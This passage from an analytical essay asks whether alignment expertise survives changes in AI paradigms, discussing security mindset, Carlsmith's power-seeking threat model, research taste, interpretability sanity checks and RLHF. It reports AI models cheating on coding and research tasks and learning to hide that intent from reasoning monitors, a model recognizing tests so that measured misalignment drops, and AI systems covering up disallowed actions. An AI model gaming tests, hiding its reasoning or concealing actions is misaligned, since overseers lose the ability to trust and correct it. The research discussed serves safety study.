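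Pope also argued that training has no adversary. If a defense blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon learn to use the other 1%, and the defense becomes nearly useless. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the mathematics of training does not change to defeat it. Pope accepted that users attack deployed models and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he advised against creating such an AI. He said nobody would recommend security mindset for raising children with good values.

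Pope's most important point about expertise concerns feedback. A security researcher who claims to have broken a system can usually prove it, so the field finds out who is good at breaking things. In alignment, people can look at the same "break" and disagree about what it means. In 2001, for example, Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and rewarding them for it. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope also doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but thinks the objection depends on untested beliefs about what rewards do to a mind. Habits learned with quick, clear feedback may lead people to make confident mistakes where feedback is scarce. Pope noted that seasoned skeptics had once argued fluently that deep learning could not work.

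### The replies

One reply is that even if training is neutral, the model it produces may not be. Training searches an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well, so whoever chooses the data and the measure of success has to consider which unintended programs would also score well. Pope agreed that the security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists, but he and his opponents disagreed about how often ordinary training produces one. Pope thought that models pretrained on large amounts of text had become much better at inferring what people mean from limited instructions, while his opponents thought that good values were a narrow target that most choices would miss.

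*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* offers a test for whether a developer is in an adversarial situation with a system. One sign is that the developer would wish the system were less capable if an assumption about it were false. For example, a developer might remove dangerous material from the training data and assume that the model therefore knows nothing about it. A clever enough model might reconstruct the material from the gap it left, and the developer would then wish the model were less capable.

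The 99% argument also looks weaker when developers train many systems. If each has an independent 1% chance of bad values, the chance that at least one of fifty has them is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Pope suggested ways to bring a 99% method close to 100%, such as training several models and having them check one another. If their failures were independent, three models would all fail only once in a million times. But models that learn from the same data by the same method may well fail together, just as Coral's seven keys did. Someone with security mindset would ask early how often the models fail together, but measuring that requires knowledge of machine learning.

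Other evidence bears on Pope's claim that larger models are more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that even game-playing systems far better than any human are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Worst-case performance may therefore lag behind average performance. Pope answered that people are not perfectly robust either, since torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, and that what matters is whether a system tries to avoid situations that would break its values.

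Security professionals disagree about how much of the security mindset carries over to AI. *Security Mindset*, by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, starts from the rule that a system does not acquire a security feature by accident. Language models fit that rule awkwardly, because they have acquired many abilities that nobody designed. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* objects that computer security takes a possible failure seriously only when somebody demonstrates it. By that standard, alignment researchers had demonstrated little at the time beyond a few kinds of failure in toy systems.

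Researchers have since demonstrated such failures in full-sized models. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a frontier model that cheated on coding tasks during training, and its written reasoning often mentioned the cheating. When they penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out. In June 2025, the testing organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3, already released, often cheated on research tasks and acknowledged when asked that users would not have wanted this. *Beyond the Black Box* covers another case, shallow safety alignment.

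Baker's result is evidence against Pope on a narrow but important point. Nothing in that training process was malicious, but the technique lost much of its value once the developers trained against it. The result doesn't show that the models had hostile goals, and it provides little evidence about how often training gives a model bad values. It also depended on knowing that the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, which is a feature of current systems. A security specialist could have guessed that a monitor would fail once developers trained against it, but would have needed to know about the written reasoning to test the guess.

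### How to build a threat model

A threat model makes a suspicion specific enough to test. The analyst names the harm, then the system and what it has access to, and writes down the shortest chain of events leading from the system to the harm, with no unstated steps. For each link, the analyst asks what evidence would make it more or less likely, given that all the earlier links have held. Conditioning on the earlier links allows the analyst to multiply the probabilities. Finally, the analyst looks for the link that is easiest to break and puts a check there.

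The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021, assigns a probability to each premise of an argument for existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith deliberately avoided the assumption, made in many older arguments, that AI systems maximize a single number. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy.

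| Premise, given the ones before it | Probability | What a researcher has to know to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 0.65 | How abilities grow with computing power and training |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | What they cost, and whether simpler tools can do the same work |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 0.40 | How training shapes goals, and whether anyone can inspect them |
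| Some systems in use do seek power, with very costly results | 0.65 | What situations they meet, and what testing misses |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | How many copies run, what they can reach, how fast people respond |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | Very little; this is mostly a judgment about value |

The running product is 0.52 after two premises, 0.208 after three, 0.135 after four and 0.054 after five. The last premise brings it to 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith later revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

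Small errors compound when estimates are multiplied. Raising each of the first five estimates by a tenth of its value would bring the result to 8.3%. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, not all the danger from AI.

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions a particular architecture, and an analyst could have written most of them before the transformer existed. The evidence for them is less general. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched the premises with related claims that its author could check against research. One was that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use. The claim makes sense for any kind of AI, but checking it means testing particular models.

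A change of paradigm enters through the numbers. Someone who regards the first premise as nearly certain after the progress since 2021 might raise it from 0.65 to 0.95, which brings the total to 7.5%. That would be an update within the current paradigm. Now suppose instead that developers switch to a kind of AI that stores its goals in a form people can read and correct before release. Building systems that don't seek power would become much easier, and the third premise might fall from 0.40 to 0.10:

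0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013

The risk drops to 1.3%, a quarter of the original figure. If the new systems were harder to inspect than today's, the third premise might rise to 0.80 and the total to 10.3%. A system whose goals are hard to inspect is also hard to test, so the fourth premise could rise with it. If it rose to 0.85, the total would be about 13%. With these invented inputs, the same six-step argument gives a tenfold difference in risk between two possible successors to current AI.

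A researcher who knew only the form of the argument could not choose between those figures, and one who knew only today's language models might leave the third premise at 0.40 out of habit. The form of the argument may also need to change. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns systems in use, which is a clear category only if training ends before use begins. If an AI never stopped learning, its goals might drift from the ones developers checked before release, so the third premise would have to cover how goals change as well as how they first arise.

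## The view that research taste is tied to its field

Research taste may not survive a change of paradigm as well as a threat model does, because the experiments that formed that taste may be a poor guide to the next kind of AI. A threat model can keep its structure even if every probability in it changes.

### What taste consists of

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind and often mentors newcomers, published an account of research taste. He uses the term broadly, to include deciding which odd result to pursue and which finding to build a paper around. He accepts that talent plays a part, but thinks people mostly learn taste from feedback, much as a neural network learns from data.

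Nanda divides taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that a direction is promising or that an odd result is noise. A conceptual framework is the slower, explicit knowledge a researcher uses to check that feeling. The strategic picture is knowing which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. Conviction is enough confidence to keep going through setbacks, and Nanda warns that people usually develop it long before their intuitions are accurate.

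When disabling one attention component in a transformer barely changes the model's answers, a newcomer may conclude that the component does nothing. A more experienced researcher suspects that another component is compensating, and disables both to check. That suspicion is useful because transformers sometimes compensate in this way, but testing it would waste time in a system that never did.

Nanda calls good judgment "a fairly general skill", but he also writes that taste "often translates poorly from other fields" and can bring bad habits with it. These statements are compatible because the first is about the stages of research within a field and the second is about moving between fields. Within a field, someone who gets better at designing experiments tends to get better at choosing problems and drawing conclusions too, partly because the same concepts and knowledge help with all three.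 Some of those concepts no longer apply in another field.

Nanda does not sort his four components by how long they last, but his examples make it fairly easy to do.

| Component | Likely to survive a change of paradigm | Has to be learned again |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | The habit of writing down a hunch and checking it later | The hunches, which come from how earlier experiments turned out |
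| Conceptual framework | Linear algebra, statistics, programming | How the new systems compute, and what each technique can show about them |
| Strategic picture | The aim, such as making advanced AI safe, and the habit of asking how a project serves it | Which approaches people have tried, and which questions are open |
| Conviction | Persistence, and a willingness to stop when the evidence is bad | Which ideas deserve the persistence |

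How quickly a researcher can relearn the skills in the last column depends on how soon feedback arrives. Designing an experiment brings feedback within hours or days, whereas choosing a problem may bring none for months. Suppose a researcher gets clear results from two experiments a week but finds out only every six months whether a project was worth choosing. If a new paradigm made everything they had learned this way obsolete, they could get ten new lessons about experiments in five weeks, but ten about choosing projects would take five years.

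Some well-known advice to newcomers splits in the same way. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, urged people in machine learning to "touch reality as soon as possible" in the title of a 2023 LessWrong post. That would be sensible for any kind of AI that people can experiment on, but finding a quick test takes knowledge of the particular kind. With a language model, a researcher can often try out an idea by typing a prompt. There might be no test that quick for an AI that learned by operating a robot for months. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote separate guides to empirical research and project selection in 2024. If Nanda is right about feedback, a reader could put the first guide into practice much sooner than the second.

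### Taste as a stock that wears out

Oliver Sourbut's essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* (2025) gives a reason to expect taste to fade even without a change of paradigm. Sourbut thinks research output depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. People choose experiments using explicit planning and taste, a learned feel for how informative an experiment will be. Sourbut points out that nobody is born with such a feel for a new material or an unfamiliar mathematical object.

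He calls taste a kind of capital that depreciates when the people who hold it age or get distracted, and when the research frontier moves and good intuitions become outdated. He expects the second kind of depreciation to be slow in steady fields and very fast in AI.

Sourbut developed the idea in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI might come to automate AI research. The forecast represents a person's research taste by a single number, 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for someone at the 99.9th percentile. Sourbut objected that this treats taste as a general skill. He thinks taste is a set of rules of thumb that people generalize from past experiments. The rules work on similar experiments but gradually fail on less similar ones, for instance as models and datasets grow, until the researcher is back to trial and error. Textbooks and interviews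 with experts can give someone a head start, but researchers need new experiments to maintain a supply of rules that work.

Long experience would give researchers less of a lead in fields where taste wears out quickly, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a researcher gains 50 units of taste a year and loses a fixed share of the existing stock. The stock levels off at 50 divided by that share, which is 500 units if the loss is 10% a year and 125 if it is 40%. After three years, a newcomer would have 27% of a veteran's stock at the 10% rate and 78% at the 40% rate.

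If a change of paradigm destroyed 80% of the fast-field veteran's stock, 25 units would remain. Three years later the veteran would have 103 units and a newcomer 98, so the old stock would hardly matter. But if the veteran also learned 50% more from each experiment, because of cleaner designs and better records, the total would be 152. Almost all of the veteran's lead would then come from learning faster, the part of the skill that doesn't depend on the paradigm. These numbers are invented, and Sourbut treats the actual speed of depreciation as an open question.

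He grants that open-mindedness and planning for novelty carry over to a new field, and that some people pick up taste faster than others, which can make taste itself look general. But he thinks experts almost always need to know a new area in some depth before they can contribute to it. He gives no data for this, and laboratory studies of scientists working outside their specialties are a better test.

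### How experimental rigor differs

A researcher uses taste to guess how an experiment will turn out, and rigor to avoid a false conclusion when the guess is wrong. A good control should therefore remain useful on a system that nobody understands yet, and may be more useful there. Researchers applied one control first to image classifiers and later to language models, so its history may show how much of it carried over.

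Before language models became the main subject of interpretability, researchers often explained an image classifier's decision with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. People tended to judge these maps by eye. If the network recognized a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the explanation seemed right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on anything the network had learned.

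One test compared a trained network's map with the map made after replacing the network's parameters with random numbers. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change a great deal. One version of the test randomized the layers cumulatively from the output layer down, and another randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

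In the other test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt". They trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although it could do no better than guess on new images. A map that reflects the real relationship between images and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. Similarly, if a tool for explaining diagnoses from medical scans gave the same explanations after someone had assigned the diagnoses at random, those explanations would reveal nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

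Two methods passed both tests: the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's output, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, for example, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original map.

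Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines in an image without a neural network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, so viewers had apparently been impressed by outlines already in the photograph.

### The same test on language models

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that their approach would apply to any explanation method. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models.

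A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few entries in a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model describe each one. To score a description, they mark tokens in some passages and ask a language model to judge, from the description alone, which passages have the right tokens marked. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

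Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on five versions of each of several models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy whose parameters they replaced with random numbers, keeping the average and spread of each original block of parameters;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input and output;
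- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that a word never looked the same twice.

In many comparisons, the random models scored about as well as the trained one. For the largest model, the random and trained results overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. A high average score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

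The question was the same as in 2018, and so was the basic step of rerunning the method on the same architecture with random parameters. Someone who knew the earlier experiment and very little about transformers could have proposed this one.

Designing and interpreting this control took specific knowledge. The way the model was made random affected the results. Copies that kept the scale of the trained parameters resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did, possibly because the scale affects how activity grows from layer to layer. The control also had to suit language. In a random transformer, a given word still enters as the same list of numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn to recognize the word even though the model has no understanding of it. The team had to break that consistency to see what a failing score looked like.

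The measure had to change as well. Adebayo and colleagues could compare two maps of one photograph, but two autoencoders have no matching latents to compare, so Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each and compared their scores. They then noticed that the scores did not capture how abstract the latents were. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "papers", which made it easy to describe and check. In the trained model, one latent responded to words about economic development. The team measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of the trained model, but the latents of the random models stayed closer to single words. So the trained model did contain more abstract features, and the team does not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing.

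Bricken and colleagues had already made this comparison in 2023 on a one-layer transformer, and found that the scores did separate the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random models among their smallest transformers, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Researchers also ran the control on larger models, but the earlier result did not carry over, much as Sourbut would expect of a lesson learned at one scale.

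Later work suggests that the test will remain useful, at least for neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) covers a similar comparison for probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity. The title refers to a well-known demonstration in which a scan of a dead salmon showed apparent brain activity because the analysis did not correct for running thousands of statistical tests. In an experiment on film reviews, probes on a trained model beat probes on randomized copies only in the middle layers. In another experiment, location became harder to read off with each randomized layer and slightly easier with each trained one. The control can therefore support a claim as well as undermine one.

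In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version they froze the dictionary entries at random values, in another they let the entries move only slightly from their starting values, and in a third they froze the part that determines when each entry becomes active. The descriptions for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of making precise edits to a model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

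Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check the autoencoders' results. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Much of the skill that went into this experiment will lose its value if researchers stop using sparse autoencoders, but the idea of planting a known answer and checking whether a method finds it will still be useful.

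This is still a single line of work, picked out with hindsight, and all of it concerns trained neural networks. A system whose rules engineers wrote by hand would have no untrained version to compare it with. Researchers disagree about the test even for neural networks, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes it. Adebayo and colleagues themselves noted that a random network's architecture already shapes how it responds to an image. Deciding what a failed test means therefore takes taste, in the sense of judgment about the system. Rigor led these researchers to run the control, but they needed to know the field to choose a good one.

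### Whether mentors and reading can replace lost taste

If people can learn taste, perhaps they would not lose much in a change of paradigm. Nanda thinks a mentor is perhaps the best way to learn it faster. A mentor can judge a project idea in an hour, while finding out by doing the project might take six months. He advises predicting the mentor's answer before asking, working out the reason for any wrong prediction, and restating the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with the restatement. Readers can use papers in a similar way by guessing the results before looking at them, though journals and conferences favor successes and many papers have serious flaws.

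This is a good answer for someone who joins an established field, but it is less convincing when the field changes, because at first nobody has much experience with the new systems. An experienced mentor may then pass on taste that fits the old systems, with more confidence than the new evidence justifies. Reading is also less helpful at first, because the useful papers don't exist yet. Sourbut adds that people usually learn more from trying research than from reading or talking about it, so even good papers would replace only part of what was lost.

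The gap might be short. A laboratory that spends two years developing a new kind of AI will have employees with some taste for it by the time outsiders notice, and those employees could teach others. But Sourbut notes that much existing taste is unspoken or proprietary, and competing companies have little reason to share it. Alignment researchers outside those companies would probably wait longest, and the shortage would affect them most when they choose problems, where their feedback is slowest.

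Most of what Nanda recommends for learning taste would still work after a change of paradigm. Recording predictions, keeping a research log and asking why a project failed don't depend on studying transformers. He also advises beginners to prefer projects that give clear results early, and to rely on other people for the larger strategic choices until their own judgment improves. Experienced researchers could still choose such projects in a new paradigm, but they might find nobody to rely on for the strategic choices.

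## The view that much knowledge of today's systems carries over

Sourbut's warning about taste applies to hunches about how an experiment will turn out. People who work on current systems also learn facts, methods and tools, and many alignment researchers think much of this knowledge would survive a paradigm change. Transformer internals, RLHF practice and tooling each include some knowledge that goes out of date within months and some that is older than the transformer, so the claim is easier to judge piece by piece.

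### Transformer internals

The arithmetic of attention will probably go out of date first. For each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers, the query, and compares it with another list, the key, for every token available to it. The model converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1. If there are only three tokens and they score 2, 1 and 0, they get about 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. Researchers who know this can find the part of a model that copies a name from earlier in a text, but the knowledge would not help them with an architecture that has no queries and keys.

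The residual stream should last longer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, so a researcher can inspect these numbers after any layer to see what the model has computed so far. Image classifiers already used this kind of addition in 2015, two years before the transformer, and Mamba has a residual stream but no attention. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the design makes it easy to add new types of layers and later phase out the old ones, so it may eventually be unclear whether a model is still a transformer.

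Many researchers also think that networks represent concepts as directions in the space these lists describe. Suppose a list had only two numbers and the direction for "French" were (0.6, 0.8). A token with the list (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for "French", and a token with (4, −3) would score 0. Researchers can also add the direction to the list, which they call steering, and see whether the model starts writing about France. This idea is also older than the transformer. In 2013, researchers found that taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to "queen".

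Ideas at this level can also turn out to be wrong while the paradigm stays the same. For several years, much of the field believed in superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents unrelated concepts in overlapping directions. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On this theory, studying single neurons is hopeless, and researchers first need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

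Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he attributes that evidence to ordinary flaws in the early image model and weak tools for studying it. When he retrained the model with standard improvements to the architecture, on the same data and at the same size, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the two signs of a neuron's activity) have one main function and only 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

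In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In a LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlights their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters thinks at least some of the work would carry over directly to the laboratories' unpublished architectures, perhaps until fully recurrent designs, which carry a memory forward from step to step, become the norm.

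Cammarata's career is a small test of what carries over. He learned to study neurons and circuits (groups of neurons that work together) in image classifiers, and he now applies the same approach to language models, which have a very different architecture and up to trillions of parameters. By his own account, he also carried over a false conclusion from the image model and held it for years. If he is right this time, some of what sparse autoencoder specialists know is no longer useful, while knowing how to follow a signal through a network has become more valuable.

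Causal intervention is the most durable part of this knowledge. Researchers change something inside the network and see how its output changes. For example, they might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and again on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and measure how strongly it favors "Paris" over "Rome". Suppose the first run scores 4 and the second −2. They then repeat the second run with one internal list of numbers copied from the first, and the score rises to 2.5. The copy closes 4.5 of the 6 points between the runs, or 75%, so the list probably carries most of the information that separates the two answers. The method only needs a system that someone can pause, edit and run again, so it would work even on one with handwritten rules.

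### Learning from human comparisons

In RLHF practice, knowledge of software libraries and training settings goes out of date fastest. Someone who has run many training jobs knows, for instance, how heavily to penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior, and when the model starts to produce strange text. The right settings differ between models and training algorithms, so a new release can make this knowledge obsolete.

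The method of learning a reward from people's comparisons has already carried over through one big change in AI. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used it on simulated robots and Atari games, with no language models involved. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Five years later, OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT. People compared pairs of answers instead of pairs of clips a second or two long, and the rest of the procedure was much the same.

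The formula for people's choices was the same in both cases. With r again standing for the reward model's score, it reads

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here a and b can be two answers or two clips of a robot. Suppose people prefer a to b 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The formula gives r(a) − r(b) = ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer b to c 75% of the time, then a leads c by about 2.2 points, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer a to c 90% of the time, though nobody has compared the two. This lets the model predict many preferences from a few comparisons. But if people actually prefer a to c only 60% of the time, perhaps because they judge that pair by a different standard, no set of scores can fit all three results.

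Developers have since changed much of the procedure. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, treats the model being tuned as its own reward model, with r(a) = β ln(p(a)/p₀(a)), where p₀(a) is the probability of answer a before tuning, p(a) is its current probability, and β is a setting. If β is 1 and tuning has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, then r(a) − r(b) = ln 4, and the comparison formula gives an 80% chance that people prefer a to b. Anyone who understood that formula could follow this change quickly, but skill at getting the older algorithm to run smoothly became less useful. Developers also use AI systems to make the comparisons, and they increasingly train models without the formula, on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests.

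It does need an understanding of over-optimization, which is probably the most durable thing that RLHF practice teaches. A model that trains hard against an imperfect measure of success eventually gets better at the measure and worse at the task. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this with a large reward model standing in for human judges, and smaller reward models that learned from its judgments. They then optimized answers against a small model and checked the large one. When they simply picked the best of many answers, true quality followed the curve

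R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β are constants that they fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the one above). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and is zero at d = 10. The small model's score keeps rising the whole time.

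The curve had a different formula with reinforcement learning, so its exact shape depends on the method, but true quality rose and then fell in both cases. The models that cheated on coding tasks at OpenAI in 2025 had a similar problem, though their measure of success was a set of tests, not something learned from comparisons. A researcher who has seen this happen would know to plot true quality against the measure for any new kind of AI, as long as there is an independent way to check quality.

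### Tools

Tools are replaced even faster. In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. By October an improved version, the R-lens, had appeared, and then a third, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) call the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts, weighting each position equally. Some positions are very noisy and distort the average. If nine positions give a value of 1 and one gives −20, the average is −1.1, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the positions into clusters, calculate a table for each cluster, and combine the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The new lens has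 the same form as the old one, so users can swap it in without changing their other software.

Someone who had memorized the details of the J-lens would have needed to update them within months. But to see why the third lens is better, a person needs to know that such a tool should measure the intermediate steps the model actually uses in its reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey judged all three lenses on that. The same standard would apply to a tool for a system without layers, though that tool could not be a Jacobian lens.

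### What Anthropic's interpretability team kept

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the same team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved toward work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Another is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

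The skill of reading a model's internal activity has become more valuable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a new way to use it. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe in ordinary words a list of numbers from the residual stream, and another copy to rebuild the list from that description. Both are rewarded for how closely the rebuilt list matches the original. Sparse autoencoders also encode and rebuild the list, but they use a few dictionary entries instead of a paragraph of text. The idea of an autoencoder therefore outlasted the dictionaries. The method also required expertise in training language models by reinforcement learning, which came from work on RLHF. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model represented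 its situation as a test without stating this in its output. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

Causal intervention also remained useful. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. Lindsey's team suspected that the model was recognizing the tests. They found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to being tested, subtracted it, and reran the tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. Researchers had developed this technique, called steering, mostly for other purposes.

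Skill in building ever more complete decompositions lost value. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they too gave up on full reverse-engineering. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity, but they couldn't say how much a given improvement mattered. When they finally tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, several predictions failed. For example, they had expected classifiers that used the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. In the Sonnet test, the autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

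Nanda and colleagues think that interpretability researchers have skills, tools and tastes that transfer well to other safety problems. But they argue that facts about a model very different from future systems are rarely useful in themselves, and that studying such a model mainly helps show which methods work. For example, they studied how a model represents whether it knows anything about a person or place. They think this taught the field more about whether autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for than about why models make things up.

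Both teams have an interest in believing that their skills transfer, and neither has tested whether newcomers would have done the new work equally well. Their goals changed, but the transformers, the residual stream and the training methods stayed much the same, so these cases are fairly good evidence that expertise survives a change of tools and much weaker evidence that it survives a change of paradigm. The new goals may even make expertise go out of date sooner. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one critic complained that choosing work by whether it will produce results within some number of years steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind most deep discoveries. Those discoveries would be the most likely to outlast the transformer.

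### If the dangerous AI is not a language model

In a 2026 post, a researcher who was about to start working on language models asked whether that work would still reduce the risk of catastrophe if the first AI able to take over was not a language model. The post defines language models broadly, as systems that developers pretrain on large amounts of data, tune further, and train throughout by small gradient steps. The alternatives include systems that gain most of their abilities by updating a memory bank, hybrids that rely on explicit symbols, and AIs that learn to act before they learn much about the world.

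The author was surprised by how much would transfer. The author thinks black-box evaluations, which test a system only by its behavior, could run on a new kind of AI "without modification". Researchers could also repeat many of their experiments. In one well-known exercise, a team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers try to find it. In another, a team trains a model on tasks that reward cheating and then checks whether it behaves badly elsewhere. Neither design requires a language model, and researchers might even be able to reuse the training tasks from the second. The author also expects methods that split internal activity into a few active parts to carry over, partly because no AI needs everything it knows for any one task. Finally, the author says this work could make researchers better at alignment in general. This is the claim most directly about people, but the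 post gives no evidence for it.

The post also covers this view's weak points. Studies of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, would transfer poorly to an AI that doesn't reason in words. More fundamentally, the new AI might generalize differently. For example, a questionnaire that reliably identifies language models that flatter their users might predict nothing about another system. And if researchers deliberately train an AI to misbehave, its behavior may resemble natural misbehavior in language models but not in the new AI, or the other way around.

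Another researcher, whose own work assumed the paradigm was "learning + search" and not language models, pointed out in a comment that many approaches assume only that an AI learns, and some assume even less. The table applies that idea to the kinds of work in the post.

| Work on today's models | What a future AI would need for it to carry over |
|---|---|
| Reading a model's chain of thought | It reasons in words that people can see |
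| Splitting internal activity into a few active parts | Researchers can record the activity, and only a few parts matter at a time |
| Repeating training experiments | People can train it toward behavior they choose |
| Black-box evaluations | It takes on tasks that testers set, and they can watch what it does |
| Control, which limits the damage an untrusted AI can do | It is a program that runs on a computer |

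"Without modification" still seems too strong. Most current evaluations are text, and testers would have to rewrite them for an AI that learned by operating robots. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, an evaluation stopped working even between two versions of the same kind of model, and noticing this took knowledge of the model's internals. The infrastructure and the list of dangers to test for would carry over more easily than the meaning of the scores.

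Another critic compared research on current language models to studying 1960s transistors to prevent future cyberattacks. Engineers could have found every way a transistor fails and still learned almost nothing about modern hacking, because later designs fixed most of those failures at a higher level of the system. The critic expects dangerous AI to consist of many models and other software, with parts that check one another. Someone replied that the worst risks probably come from the opaque parts of such a system, and that much of the research would apply to any deep network trained by gradients. If so, researchers would still need their knowledge of networks, but they would also have to learn how the whole system behaves. The critic granted that a group skilled in experiments on current models could switch to studying whatever comes next.

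### Byrnes's case for a different design

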